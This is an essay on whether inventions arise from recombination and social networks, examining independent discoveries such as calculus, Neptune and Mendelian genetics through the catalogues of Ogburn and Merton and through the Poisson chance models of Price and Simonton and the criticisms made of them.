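# Innovation as recombination in social networks, and the evidence from independent discovery

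## Three claims about where inventions come from

Recombination creates something new by joining existing ideas, parts or techniques for the first time. Many economists, anthropologists and sociologists regard it as the main source of new technology and of much new science. They contrast this with an older view that inventions come from a few exceptional people. Part of their case rests on independent discovery. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz separately developed calculus in the seventeenth century, and Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace separately arrived at evolution by natural selection in the nineteenth. If two people can reach the same idea independently, perhaps neither was as necessary to it as history books suggest.

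### Invention and innovation

Scholars distinguish invention from innovation in different ways. Economists usually require an innovation to reach the market. Fagerberg (2003), in *Innovation*, defines invention as the first occurrence of an idea for a new product or process, and innovation as its first commercialization. The OECD's *Oslo Manual 2018* (2018), a set of guidelines for measuring innovation, requires only implementation, meaning that somebody has put the idea to use or made it available to others. The anthropologist Henrich (2009), in *Why societies vary in their rates of innovation*, defines an invention as a useful novelty, which becomes an innovation when it has spread through a population.

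Henrich's version suits questions about whole societies, and his account of scurvy shows why. Between 1500 and 1800 the disease killed more sailors than all other causes combined. In 1601 Captain James Lancaster's lead ship carried lemon juice for its crew, who stayed healthy, while 110 of the 278 men on his other ships died. Accounts conflict on whether Lancaster intended the comparison. The British Navy didn't adopt the remedy until 1795, so the invention existed for nearly two centuries before it became an innovation. The merchant fleet took another seventy years.

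Sometimes the delay occurs because an idea depends on technology that doesn't exist yet. Leonardo da Vinci reportedly had quite advanced ideas for an airplane, but as Fagerberg points out, he lacked the materials, the production skills and above all a power source, which the internal combustion engine later provided.

A society can therefore raise its rate of innovation, in Henrich's sense, without anyone in it inventing more, if its existing good ideas spread further.

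### The printing press, taken apart

The German goldsmith Johannes Gutenberg built his press around 1440. Most of what went into it was old.

| Part | Earlier history | What Gutenberg did with it |
|---|---|---|
| Screw press | Romans introduced it in the first century AD; farmers pressed grapes and olives with it | Adapted it to press evenly on paper, with a movable table for changing sheets quickly |
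| Movable type | Bi Sheng made it from baked clay in eleventh-century China; Korean printers produced a book with metal type in 1377 | Cast uniform letters from an alloy of lead, tin and antimony |
| Cheap paper | Water-powered paper mills were running by 1282 | Used it alongside parchment |
| Codex (the bound book with pages) | It dates from the Roman Empire | Kept it |
| Ink | Earlier printers used water-based ink | Switched to an oil-based ink that suited metal type |

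He also devised a hand mold, which let a printer cast letter after letter to the same pattern. His earlier work as a goldsmith helped because it had taught him about metals. The alphabet helped too, since his type case probably had about 290 compartments, whereas a Chinese printer needed thousands of characters. The same basic idea therefore worked far better in Europe than it had in East Asia. It is unknown whether Gutenberg had heard of the Asian type.

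*Innovation in the collective brain* (Muthukrishna and Henrich, 2016), which treats a society as one problem-solving network of people learning from each other, gives Gutenberg very little credit. It grants that he made some improvements but describes his real contribution as popularizing techniques that were already available. That seems too harsh, because the other parts would not have worked together without the alloy and the hand mold. The hand mold could also be broken down, into metal casting and the shapes of letters, but if we keep breaking inventions down this way, we will eventually find recombination in all of them, and the word will no longer distinguish one kind of invention from another.

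### The claims and how they come apart

Three claims tend to travel together in this literature:

- **(a)** New things consist of existing parts.
- **(b)** The rate of innovation depends on how many people are connected, and how well.
- **(c)** Individual inventors are replaceable, since someone else would soon have done the same.

Muthukrishna and Henrich defend all three claims more or less together. They describe new ideas arising where previously isolated ideas meet, link innovation to the size and connectedness of populations, and hold that innovations "do not require heroic geniuses". Katie Dowbiggin and Muthukrishna say most bluntly that individual inventors are replaceable, in *Innovations are rarely (if ever) the product of a single individual* (LSE Business Review, 2016). Elisha Gray filed a patent for the telephone on the same day as Alexander Graham Bell, and they argue that we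 would have telephones today even if Bell or Gray had never lived.

All three claims may be true. Still, none of them implies another.

Leonardo's airplane is a case where (a) holds and (b) gives no help. The machine needed an engine, as one would expect if new things consist of existing parts. Yet introducing Leonardo to every other person alive in 1500 would not have got it off the ground, because none of them had an engine either. (Over centuries, a larger and better-connected population might well have produced the engine sooner, so the example separates the claims only in the short run.)

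For the reverse, connections can matter where recombination plays no part at all. Henrich has a small model of this. Everyone in a large population has the same chance ε of hitting on some useful novelty unaided. Anyone who misses it can observe k other people, and picks it up from each one who has it with probability t. The share of people who end up with the novelty, p, then satisfies

p = ε + (1 − ε)[1 − (1 − tp)^k]

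The first term is the share of people who invent the novelty themselves, and the rest is the share who learn it from at least one contact. If t is 0.2 and ε is 0.001, fewer than 1 percent of people end up with the novelty when everyone has four contacts, compared with about 91 percent when everyone has twelve. Making everyone a hundred times more inventive raises the twelve-contact figure only to about 92 percent.

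Henrich concludes that interconnectedness matters more than individual inventiveness. His model supports this for the spread of a novelty, but it cannot show that connected people invent more, because he fixes the chance of invention in advance. He also assumes from the start that inventors are replaceable. If each person's chance of making the invention (ε) is one in a thousand, about a thousand people in a population of a million make it independently. The equation does not require the novelty to have parts. It could be a lucky accident, like the mold that killed Alexander Fleming's bacteria and led to penicillin, and when more people are at work, there are more accidents for somebody to notice.

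Gutenberg's press shows why (a) does not imply (c). Europe had screw presses for well over a thousand years and paper mills for a century and a half before anyone there combined them with metal type. Even when all the parts exist, someone may not be about to combine them, particularly when the job also requires a goldsmith's skill. A defender of replaceability can answer that the demand was new, since universities and a growing urban middle class wanted more books than scribes could copy, and that someone else would soon have met it. That may be true, but the existence of the parts cannot settle the question. Oxygen is the opposite case. Carl Wilhelm Scheele, Joseph Priestley and Antoine Lavoisier all have a claim to its discovery, which makes each of them look replaceable, but oxygen already existed in nature and was not assembled from parts.

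The remaining claims, (b) and (c), can conflict. If only one person in ten million can make a certain kind of discovery, a country of a hundred million will have about ten such people and a country of ten million about one. Population then matters a great deal, even though no ordinary colleague could replace any of them. But if Bell and Gray could each have replaced the other, the second of them added nothing to the world's stock of inventions. Doubling the number of inventors would mostly produce duplicates if a dozen people were always days away from every discovery.

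### What counts as evidence for each

The evidence for replaceability comes mainly from counts of multiples. A multiple is a discovery or invention that two or more people or teams made independently; a singleton is one made only once, as far as the record shows. Each multiple is a natural test of what would have happened without one of the discoverers, because someone else made the same discovery or invention.

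The test has limits, though. Independent discoverers did not get the idea from each other, but they may still have drawn on the same sources. Darwin and Wallace had both read Thomas Malthus on population and Robert Chambers's *Vestiges of the Natural History of Creation*, and both had traveled widely among islands. Muthukrishna and Henrich therefore cite such cases in support of recombination too, because people with the same ingredients arrive at the same result. A multiple also might not have had another inventor soon. Zero is a multiple, but Henrich counts only two inventions of it, one in India and one by the Maya, while most societies adopted it soon after they encountered it. A society waiting for its own inventor might have waited a very long time. Singletons are no easier to interpret, since a published discovery gives everyone else a reason to stop looking.

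The obvious way to test the claim that new things consist of existing parts is to take inventions apart, as with the press, but people choose which inventions to examine. Muthukrishna and Henrich admit that, without a systematic analysis of a random set of innovations, they have to rely on case studies. Patents and scientific papers provide a more complete record because both refer to earlier work, although the meaning of those references is less obvious than it seems.

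A citation shows that a paper's authors chose to name an earlier work. They may have built on it, or may only be disagreeing with it or giving background. Citations don't capture conversations, hands-on skills, or ideas so familiar that nobody names their source. Physicists, for example, use calculus without citing Newton or Leibniz.

Patent citations serve a legal purpose. A patent gives its owner a temporary right to exclude others from using an invention, and its front page lists the "prior art", the earlier documents against which the patent office judged whether the invention was new and non-obvious. *Beyond the front page* (Verluise, Cristelli and colleagues, 2025) describes how this list is compiled in the United States. The applicant discloses the prior art they know of, attorneys often add references, and the examiner runs a separate search and has the final say. An inventor may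 never have seen some of the patents on the list, so it is closer to a list of related inventions than to a list of the ones the inventor drew on.

Verluise and colleagues propose using the citations in a patent's text, where applicants often have to explain how to make the invention work, instead of those on its front page. They matched 49.5 million in-text citations, only about a quarter of which also appeared on the front page. The patents cited in the text were closer to the citing patents in wording and geography than those cited on the front page. According to a survey of patent attorneys, an in-text citation is 19 to 44 percent more likely to come from the inventor than a front-page citation supplied by the applicant. In-text citations are therefore a better guide to the inventor's thinking, but still a limited one.

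Patent citations are also hard to compare over time. Kuhn, Younge and Marco (2020), in *Patent citations reexamined*, found that a small minority of applications now generates a large majority of citations, and that citing and cited patents have become much less similar. A change in citation patterns may therefore reflect changes in how applicants file rather than how they invent.

Many inventions never enter the patent record. *Innovation without Patents* (Moser, 2012) found that 89 percent of British exhibits at the 1851 world's fair had no patent. Using survey data from 2008 to 2015, *Innovation, Patenting and Appropriability* (Mezzanotti and Simcoe, 2025) found that 1.4 percent of US firms obtain patents, although those firms account for 87 percent of research and development investment. Firms rated trade secrets as more important than ordinary patents, and inventions kept secret generate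 no citations. Patent data probably reflect formal research spending fairly well, but they are a poor guide to the small improvements that other firms make.

Evidence that innovation depends on connections between people has to come from comparing populations. Researchers have counted the tools of Pacific island societies of different sizes, compared patenting across cities, and run laboratory experiments that vary how many people each participant can learn from. Muthukrishna and Henrich interpret all of these studies as support for the claim. The experiments show cause most clearly, because outside the laboratory causation can run the other way. A city may have many inventors because it is well connected, or because inventors move there for other reasons.

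These claims also affect what to expect from artificial intelligence. If a civilization's output comes from a network of minds, how far could one mind, however able, exceed that output? The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has discussed this question with Henrich. The answer depends on which of the three claims holds, and how strongly.

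## Catalogues of simultaneous discovery, 1917 to 1963

The Scottish essayist Thomas Carlyle argued in the 1840s that the history of the world was at bottom the history of its great men. In *Hereditary Genius* (1869), Francis Galton gave this view a biological form. He traced eminent men through their families and concluded that they had inherited their ability. He also attributed the many great men of classical Athens to Athenians being born abler than any people since. Galton went on to found eugenics, the movement to improve populations by selective breeding, which had a large educated following by the 1910s. Writers had discussed simultaneous discoveries and their possible implications since at least the early nineteenth century. The scholars who made them a standard argument in sociology, from 1917 onward, were trying to show that Galton had attributed far too much to heredity.

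### Kroeber's case against heredity

In *The Superorganic*, the anthropologist Kroeber (1917) agreed with Galton that people differ in inborn ability and that inventors have more of it than most. But he denied that heredity could explain why civilizations advance. Any large group, he argued, has about the same share of able people in every generation, so ability can't account for changes in what the group achieves. Athens accomplished far more in 450 BC than in 550 BC, and a century is much too short for the inborn makeup of Athenians to have changed enough to explain the difference. The culture that able people grew up in had changed. He thought a hundred Aristotles among our cave-dwelling ancestors would have done less for science than a dozen plodding researchers in the twentieth century.

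Simultaneous discovery was Kroeber's main evidence that culture determines which discoveries people make, and when. If natural selection had needed one exceptional mind, it would be a strange coincidence for Darwin and Wallace to have reached it independently. Kroeber listed over a dozen such coincidences, including the telephone, photography, anesthetics and the prediction of Neptune, and said he could fill a volume with them. He also included the South Pole, which hardly counts as independent, because the two expeditions that reached it in one summer knew they were racing each other. He then imagined Wallace dying at sea and Darwin falling fatally ill before he published. He said biologists would still have had natural selection soon afterwards, because other people, whom he didn't name, were close behind.

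Kroeber's favorite case was genetics. Gregor Mendel published his experiments on heredity in 1865, to almost no effect. In 1900 Hugo de Vries, Carl Correns and Erich von Tschermak arrived at the same principles within weeks of each other. Kroeber wrote that without those three, six others would have announced the principles within a year. He even claimed that Mendelian heredity could only have been discovered in 1900. But Mendel had discovered it thirty-five years earlier, so the claim holds only if a discovery doesn't count until other people take it up, which is closer to what Henrich calls innovation. The case is mixed evidence on whether inventors are replaceable. The three were replaceable in 1900, but nobody besides Mendel found the principles in the thirty-five years before that, even though hardly anyone had taken in his paper and so nobody had a reason to stop looking.

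Kroeber made one reservation, which he thought unimportant. Beethoven, born in Newton's place, would probably not have worked out calculus, so ability may come in distinct kinds. This matters more than Kroeber allowed, because if a discovery needs a rare and particular talent, the supply of people who could make it may be steady but very small.

### The 148 cases

The sociologist William Ogburn had been impressed by eugenics. According to the Society for the History of Technology's *William Fielding Ogburn*, Kroeber and other anthropologists changed his mind in the years after 1914. *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) replaced Kroeber's handful of examples with a list of 148, and Ogburn reprinted the list with a longer argument in *Social Change* (1922).

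Dorothy Thomas compiled the cases from histories of astronomy, mathematics, chemistry, physics, electricity, physiology, biology, psychology and practical mechanical invention. Nearly all date from the last few centuries, and most are scientific. Only the final thirteen are general mechanical inventions, such as the sewing machine and the typewriter, though the electrical entries include the telegraph and the telephone. Where it was unclear who deserved credit, Ogburn and Thomas followed historians' usual practice. They put question marks beside doubtful names and dates, and left out the circulation of the blood because Andrea Cesalpino's contribution in 1571 and William Harvey's in 1616 seemed too different.

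Ogburn argued that an invention needs both mental ability and the right existing elements. Inventors come from the upper part of the range of ability in their generation. That range can stay the same for a very long time, so a rise in the number of inventions doesn't require an abler population. But the stock of existing elements changes enormously. Nobody in the last ice age could have invented the streetcar, however clever they were or badly they needed one. Once boats and steam engines existed, somebody was very likely to combine them. The telegraph used familiar elements, namely electricity, coils, batteries and a circuit, and its novelty lay mostly in combining them.

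This is already the recombination argument. Ogburn concluded from it that the larger the stock of existing inventions, the more people should invent, so the stock should grow somewhat like money at compound interest. He expected actual growth to be much less smooth, because some inventions, such as steam power, lead to a great many others while some lead to very few.

He was more careful than Kroeber about inevitability. The wheel troubled him, since people seemed to have invented it in only one place. Rolling logs and domesticated animals were evidently not enough to produce it. He answered that some further cultural condition must have been missing elsewhere, and that we call it chance because we don't know what that condition was. That may be right, but if we can always add another missing condition after the fact, no invention could count against the theory.

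### How good are the entries?

Neptune is one of the best examples of simultaneous discovery. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier each calculated where an unseen planet ought to be from irregularities in the motion of Uranus, and neither used the other's work. Both had the same observations and the same theory of gravity, as Ogburn's argument requires.

The nebular hypothesis, the idea that the solar system condensed out of a cloud, is a less convincing example. The list credits Immanuel Kant in 1755 and Pierre-Simon Laplace in 1796, though Ogburn admitted that Laplace's account has more scientific detail. Whether they made the same discovery depends on how detailed the description is, because a one-line summary fits both accounts but a page of physics would fit only Laplace's. Across the whole list, shorter descriptions produce more multiples. The forty-one-year gap also fits poorly with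 the claim that a second discoverer usually follows soon after the first.

The doubt about the telescope is whether its inventors worked independently. The entry has nine claimants, including Hans Lippershey in 1608 and Galileo in 1609, but Galileo had heard about the Dutch instrument before he built his own, and knowing that such a thing works is a big advantage. Ogburn and Thomas marked this entry "claimed by", as they did the flying machine, which they credited to the Wright brothers, Samuel Langley "and others". Langley worked on the same problem as the Wrights but didn't solve it. He flew models without a pilot in the 1890s, but his full-sized aircraft crashed on launch in December 1903, days before the Wrights flew theirs.

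Some episodes also appear on the list twice. Louis Cailletet and Raoul Pictet are listed for liquefying oxygen and again for a method of liquefying gases. Robert Mayer and James Joule are listed for both the conservation of energy and the mechanical equivalent of heat.

Even the discoverer may not know whether a discovery was independent. The statistician W. Allen Wallis co-wrote a 1956 textbook that numbered each table by the page it was on, which he believed was a new idea. An economist wrote to him that a 1932 handbook had done the same. Wallis replied that the handbook was almost certainly in his office, and that although he didn't remember opening it, he might have seen the system there and forgotten. The sociologist Merton (1963) told this story in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* as a possible case of cryptomnesia, in which someone mistakes a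 forgotten memory for a new idea.

Still, a strict reader could strike out half of the 148 cases and 74 would remain, which is too many to dismiss as freak events. Ogburn and Thomas found independent discoveries in every field they looked at.

### Merton turns the question around

Merton thought hardly anyone had taken the subject further in the forty years since that list. He and Elinor Barber examined 264 multiples in detail. He counted discoveries as multiples even if they were made years apart, provided the later scientist didn't know of the earlier discovery.

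They found that 92 percent of the 36 multiples from before 1700 had led to strenuous disputes over priority, meaning who was first. The share was 72 percent for the eighteenth century and only 33 percent for the first half of the twentieth. Merton suggested that the decline came because scientists had come to expect that others would make the same discoveries. Another possibility is that historians know about the early cases because of the quarrels. Two seventeenth-century scholars who made the same discovery and didn't fight about it would have left much less of a record.

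Merton made his boldest claim in *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery* (1961). He proposed that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" (quoted on the University of Turku blog *Classics in Historiography of Science*), and that singletons, which most people treat as normal, need special explanation. He thought many singletons were forestalled multiples. Someone else would have made the discovery, but the first person published and everyone else stopped. The blog gives the example of Henry Cavendish, many of whose findings remained unknown after his death, so other scientists made the same discoveries again.

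He supported this by pointing to how scientists behave. They keep early work secret, rush out unfinished papers to stake a claim, and fight bitterly over who was first. A sample of leading American scientists named rivalry as the most frequent spur to their work after curiosity. When Wallace's paper arrived, Darwin wrote that it seemed hard to lose his "priority of many years' standing", and then that it was miserable of him to care. Merton (1968), in *Behavior Patterns of Scientists*, found the same race for priority in James Watson's account of discovering the structure of DNA, with the Cavendish Laboratory in Cambridge competing against Caltech. Scientists who hurry like this must believe that someone else is about to make the same discovery, and their belief carries some weight because they know their own fields. The historian John Hedley Brooke considered this one of Merton's more plausible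 arguments.

Scientists' hurry to publish is evidence that they believe they have rivals, but they can be wrong. Merton's paper describes how Sigmund Freud looked back fondly on his years of "splendid isolation", when he could put off publishing for as long as he liked because he had no priority to defend. Freud later found that the writer Josef Popper-Lynkeus had independently arrived at an essential part of his theory of dreams. Other scientists could presumably make the opposite mistake and hurry when they have no rival.

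### Genius as several people in one

Merton thought that multiples were compatible with the existence of genius. He rejected both the heroic theory, in which all basic advances come from geniuses, and the opposite theory, in which science would have gone much the same without them. He argued that a genius is equivalent to a considerable number of other scientists, of varying talent, who would eventually have made the same discoveries between them. Edge's *Kaleidoscopic Discovery Engine* quotes his summary of the genius as "merely an efficient source of insight".

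His evidence was that the great scientists appear repeatedly in multiples. In Ogburn and Thomas's list, for example, William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, is in five entries: two on the mathematics of potentials, one on the size of molecules, one on the conservation of energy and one on its dissipation. He shares them with twelve other people, none of whom appears with him twice. So even if every entry is sound, it would have taken at least five of those people to replace Thomson in the five discoveries.

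Merton improved on Kroeber by arguing that others could have made each of a scientist's discoveries, while allowing that the loss of one person could delay a whole series of them. But the evidence covers only the discoveries of a genius that others also made independently. Merton assumed that someone would eventually have made the rest, and he set no limit on how long that might take.

Merton recognized that discoveries are inevitable only under certain conditions. Historians know who solved a problem, but usually not how many people tried and failed. It may take many searchers to make a solution likely within a given time. Merton therefore warned funders against cutting "wasteful duplication", because a discovery might become far from inevitable if they supported only one team per problem. Whether a discoverer is replaceable thus depends partly on how many people are working on the problem,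 which ties Merton's argument to the claim about population.

### The missing denominator

None of these catalogues can show how common multiples are. Ogburn and Thomas looked only for multiples, so they had no list of singletons to compare with the 148 they found. If those 148 came from a total of 200 discoveries of similar standing, about three-quarters of discoveries would be multiples, but if the total were 20,000, fewer than one in a hundred would be.

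Ogburn considered listing the inventions made only once but decided that the list would mean little, because nobody has reason to reinvent what is already widely known. That is true, but a count of them is still needed, because he said his list of multiples was meant to demonstrate "a great prevalence" of them, and prevalence is a proportion.

The choice of sources probably also made multiples look more common than they were. Histories of science concentrate on famous problems, which attract many researchers, and on discoveries with rival claimants, who leave letters, pamphlets and lawsuits. A minor result that interested only its discoverer is unlikely to appear in one.

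Merton's hypothesis makes the problem harder to fix. He treats multiples as evidence that discoveries are inevitable, and holds that singletons would also have been multiples if publication had not stopped others from making the same discovery. The encyclopedia article *Final Multiple Discovery* (2026) reports the complaint that the theory leaves singletons unexplained. If anything, I think it explains them too easily, since it would fit equally well whether they made up a tenth of all discoveries or nine-tenths.

 

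A fair test would have to start from all the discoveries in a field, before anyone knew which were multiples. Later researchers tried to account for the missing singletons (discoveries made only once) by estimating their number with chance models such as the Poisson distribution, or by searching complete records. *Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) searched more than 40 million papers.

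## Chance models of simultaneous discovery and their critics, 1963 to 1986

The catalogues left out singletons, but they recorded each multiple's grade, the number of people who had made the discovery independently. Most multiples were doublets, with two discoverers. Triplets were much rarer, and higher grades rarer still. In 1963 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price suggested that this pattern would arise if people hit on possible discoveries at random. If so, researchers might use the known grades to estimate how many discoveries people make only once and how many they miss altogether.

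### Apples and blindfolded men

Price imagined 1,000 apples on a tree and 1,000 blindfolded men, each reaching up to grab an apple at random. Some men get an apple to themselves, some grab the same apple as another man, and some apples are left untouched. The apples represent the discoveries possible at a given time, and the men represent scientists.

Consider a single apple. Each of the n men has a small chance p of grabbing it, so the average number of hands on it is μ = np. Here n is 1,000 and p is one in a thousand, which makes μ equal to 1. The chance that exactly k men grab the apple is

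P(k) = [n! / (k!(n − k)!)] × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

The part in square brackets counts the ways to choose which k men succeed. The rest is the chance that those men grab the apple and all the others miss. When n is large and k is small, n!/(n − k)! is very close to n^k, so the bracket and p^k together come to about (np)^k / k!, which is μ^k / k!. The chance that everyone else misses gets close to e^(−μ), where e is about 2.718. Multiplying the two gives the Poisson distribution:

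P(k) = e^(−μ) μ^k / k!

The formula depends only on the product μ. A hundred scientists who each have one chance in a hundred of making a discovery would produce nearly the same pattern as a thousand scientists who each have one chance in a thousand. The grades alone therefore can't show whether a field advances through a few able people or many ordinary ones.

When μ is 1, about 37 percent of the possible discoveries have no discoverer, 37 percent have exactly one, and 26 percent have two or more. If the number of men doubles to 2,000, μ rises to 2, the share with no discoverer falls to about 14 percent, and the share with two or more rises to 59 percent. The men now pick about 865 different apples instead of 632, so doubling the number of searchers yields only 37 percent more discoveries, and most of the extra effort produces duplicates.

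The model also gives a figure for how replaceable discoverers are. When μ is 1, about 368 of the 1,000 men have an apple to themselves, and the other 632 share 264 apples. Only 42 percent of the discoveries made are multiples, but 63 percent of discoverers share their discovery with someone else, because each multiple involves at least two people. If a randomly chosen discoverer had never lived, there would be a 37 percent chance that nobody else made the discovery in the period the model covers.

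### Simonton tests the model

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton compared Price's model with the catalogues in 1978. He reports in *Abstracts 1-199*, a list of summaries of his papers, that the Poisson distribution predicted almost all of the variation in grades in both Ogburn and Thomas's list and Merton's. The following year he used a larger collection of 579 multiples, along with data on 789 scientists and inventors, to compare chance, genius and the zeitgeist (social and intellectual conditions) as explanations for multiples. He examined the grades across all fields and within single disciplines, as well as how scientists' eminence related to the number of multiples they took part in and to whether they came first. Chance explained the data best, followed by the zeitgeist.

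In 1986 Simonton put the chance that nobody makes a given possible discovery at over one third. In the Poisson model that chance is e^(−μ), so his estimate of μ must have been below about 1.1.

A value that low is hard to reconcile with strict social determinism, the view that discoveries are inevitable once conditions are right. If people missed only 1 percent of possible discoveries, μ would be about 4.6, and quadruplets would be nearly twice as common as doublets. But in Merton's collection, doublets outnumber quadruplets by more than ten to one.

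Simonton thought the results counted equally against the theory that science depends on great geniuses, because luck seemed to play such a large part. The fit to the Poisson curve gives less support to this conclusion, because a few exceptional scientists, each with a better chance of success, could produce the same grades as many ordinary ones.

Simonton later left more room for ability. In *Creativity in Science* (Simonton, 2004), he wrote that the role of chance doesn't mean creative scientists are merely lucky, because some of them seem to be lucky again and again. Part of genius may be a capacity to exploit chance. According to the publisher's description, the book's central thesis is that chance is the primary cause of scientific creativity, and that logic, genius and the zeitgeist mainly help or limit a random process of combining ideas. In this version of the recombination argument,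 individuals can still differ greatly in how well they recombine ideas.

### The discoveries nobody made

Simonton's claim about missed discoveries depends on extrapolating beyond the data. The catalogues include only discoveries made independently by two or more people, so researchers fit a curve to these multiples and extend it back to discoveries made by one person and then by none.

Merton's 264 multiples show how much this depends on the choice of curve. The table compares them with two chance models. The Poisson model assumes 1,000 possible discoveries, all equally easy, with μ equal to 1. The other assumes about 2,930 possible discoveries, some much easier than others, with μ following an exponential distribution that has an average of 0.43.

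| Number of discoverers | Merton's collection | Poisson model, all equally easy | Chance model, some easier than others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unknown | 368 | 2,053 |
| 1 | Not collected | 368 | 616 |
| 2 | 179 | 184 | 185 |
| 3 | 51 | 61 | 55 |
| 4 | 17 | 15 | 17 |
| 5 | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| 6 or more | 11 | 1 | 2 |

Both models give a total of 264 multiples, but this isn't evidence for either, because we can choose the number of possible discoveries to match the total. Only the proportions between grades test the models. The model with unequal discoveries fits these proportions slightly better, but it implies that people missed 70 percent of possible discoveries, compared with 37 percent in the Poisson model. It also implies that 30 percent of the discoveries people made were multiples, compared with 42 percent in the Poisson model.

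Predicting "almost all" of the variation in grades is also easier than it sounds, because most of the variation comes from doublets being far more common than all other grades, and any steeply falling curve will capture that. Both models predict far fewer than the eleven observed discoveries with six or more discoverers, and Li and colleagues also found an excess at the high end in larger collections.

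Simonton's own simulations had the same problem. In *Multiple discovery*, Simonton (1986) built six simulations on the same chance mechanism and added complications, such as using up the available discoveries, letting scientists hear of each other's successes and failures, and making some discoveries more likely than others. All six produced the same distribution of multiples, but they gave different numbers of possible discoveries that nobody makes, which he called "nulltons". We therefore can't use the catalogues to determine which of the six is right, or how many possible discoveries scientists have missed.

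Some discoveries are probably easier to make than others. In *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics*, Whitty (2018) describes a theorem about algebraic structures called Moufang loops, for which at least three independent proofs appeared around 2003. All of them relied on a 70-page classification that Peter Kleidman had completed in 1987, which put the result within reach of several people. By contrast, Tom Fowler proved a conjecture about coloring graphs in 1998 with specialized methods that only a small, well-coordinated group was using. Whitty thinks there was very little chance of someone else proving it at the same time.

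How someone states a problem also changes the odds of solving it. The psychologist Herbert Simon described a curve-fitting puzzle to eight colleagues separately over lunch, without telling them where it came from. Five of them found the answer within minutes. It was Max Planck's formula for the radiation from a hot body, work that had won him a Nobel Prize. Simonton presents this as support for the view that discovery follows a logic anyone trained can apply. But Simon had already chosen the relevant data and described the curve's shape at each end, so his experiment suggests only that many people can solve a problem once someone has stated it well.

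### When one discovery changes the chance of the next

Unlike Price's blindfolded men, scientists can see what others are doing by reading their papers. In 1983 the sociologists Augustine Brannigan and Richard Wanner took this into account with a model based on a "contagious" Poisson distribution, in which each discovery changes the chance that someone else will make the same one.

Price explained contagion using an urn of red and black balls. Someone draws a ball, puts it back, and adds another of the same color, which makes that color more likely on the next draw. In Brannigan and Wanner's model the contagion is negative. One discovery makes another less likely because news of the first spreads and other scientists stop working on the problem.

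Negative contagion would weaken Simonton's case against inevitability. In the simple Poisson model, a low grade (few independent discoverers) indicates a low chance of discovery. With negative contagion, it may only mean that news of the first discovery spread quickly enough to forestall others, as with Merton's forestalled multiples.

The standard way to test for contagion is to compare the mean number of discoverers with the variance, which measures how widely the numbers spread around that mean. In the usual contagious Poisson model,

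variance = mean × e^β

where β is the strength of the contagion. If β is zero, the variance equals the mean and the model becomes the ordinary Poisson. Negative contagion makes the variance smaller than the mean, because news of a discovery prevents very high grades.

Simonton (1986), in *Multiples, Poisson distributions, and chance*, replied that the two models made practically the same predictions because the mean and variance were so close. The remaining contagion was small and positive in Ogburn and Thomas's list, Merton's and his own, the opposite of what Brannigan and Wanner's theory required. He added that both models implied fewer multiples than either singletons or discoveries nobody made.

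This was a good answer to the claim that the contagious model fits better, but a weaker one to the idea that communication stops people from duplicating discoveries. Nobody can calculate the mean and variance for all possible discoveries directly, because the catalogues leave out those with fewer than two discoverers. Both figures have to come from a fitted curve, so they depend on its assumptions.

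Differences in how hard discoveries are to make can also look like positive contagion. A discovery that one person has made is more likely to be an easy one, so other people are more likely to have made it too, even if nobody influenced anybody. This could hide a real negative effect of communication.

Simonton himself needed communication to explain the timing of independent discoveries. The simple Poisson model gives the number of discoverers but not the dates of their discoveries, so it cannot explain why those discoveries fall close together. In another 1986 paper, he explained this with a contagious model, in which news of a discovery discourages later attempts. Most duplicates must then come soon after the first discovery, before the news has spread.

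### Are they the same discovery?

All of these models assume that we can count how many people made the same discovery. Three critics argued that many supposed multiples are different discoveries grouped under one name.

The economist Jacob Schmookler objected in 1966 that entries in Ogburn and Thomas's list often name a whole class of inventions that worked in different ways. Edward Constant, a historian of technology, developed the point in 1978 using steam turbines and Pelton water wheels as examples. Gustaf de Laval's turbine of the 1880s used jets of steam to drive a single wheel at great speed, which suited small machines. Charles Parsons's turbine, from the same decade, let the steam expand gradually through many sets of blades and could power electricity stations and ships. Both are called steam turbines, but they were not interchangeable in every job.

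In 1983, the economist and historian of economics Don Patinkin proposed that someone should get credit for a scientific discovery only if it was the central message of their work, not a passing remark or one piece of a different argument. By this standard, he denied that Michał Kalecki and a group of Swedish economists had independently discovered the theory in John Maynard Keynes's *General Theory*. The test is useful because people who already know a theory can easily find hints of it in older writing. But it is strict enough that it could deny credit to a scientist who had the whole idea without seeing that it was the most important part of the work.

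The test makes a difference in Mendel's case. Brannigan argues in *The Reification of Mendel* that Mendel's paper was about whether crossing plants can produce new species, and that biologists around 1900 reinterpreted it in light of their own disputes. If Brannigan is right, the three scientists of 1900 did not simply repeat Mendel's discovery, and Mendel is no longer a counterexample to Kroeber's claim that the discovery had to wait until 1900.

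Conservation of energy raises a similar doubt. Whitty quotes the historian Thomas Kuhn's view that several people produced various experimental and conceptual elements in a short time, which scientists later combined into the theory. On this view, those people had not really discovered conservation of energy simultaneously.

Despite this objection, some multiples in mathematics are hard to explain away, because mathematical results are usually precise enough to compare. The Bernoulli numbers, a sequence used in formulas for adding up powers of whole numbers, appeared posthumously in the work of Takakazu Seki in Japan in 1712 and in that of Jacob Bernoulli in Switzerland in 1713. Whitty reports that historians who looked for contact between the two traditions concluded that the discoveries were independent.

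*Re-inventing Willis*, a paper on repeated discoveries in the mathematics of random growth, deliberately counts a rediscovery only when people reached the same result by the same approach. Even so, almost everything in its table was rediscovered at least once. The table also includes Price's 1965 finding about how citations are distributed among scientific papers, which other researchers made again in 1997 and 1998. Because the paper is about reinventions, its table can't show how common they are, but it does show that many meet a strict definition.

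Partial overlap also counts against the idea that each discoverer was unique. In 1971 Stephen Cook, in Toronto, proved that a certain logic problem is at least as hard as every other problem in a very large class. Leonid Levin, in Moscow, independently found a result that Whitty calls roughly equivalent. Without Cook, computer scientists would have had Levin's version to build on, so they would have lost much less than if nobody else had been working on the question. Similarly, Parsons's exact turbine design may have been his alone, but de Laval's machine shows that he was not the only person who could get useful power from a steam turbine.

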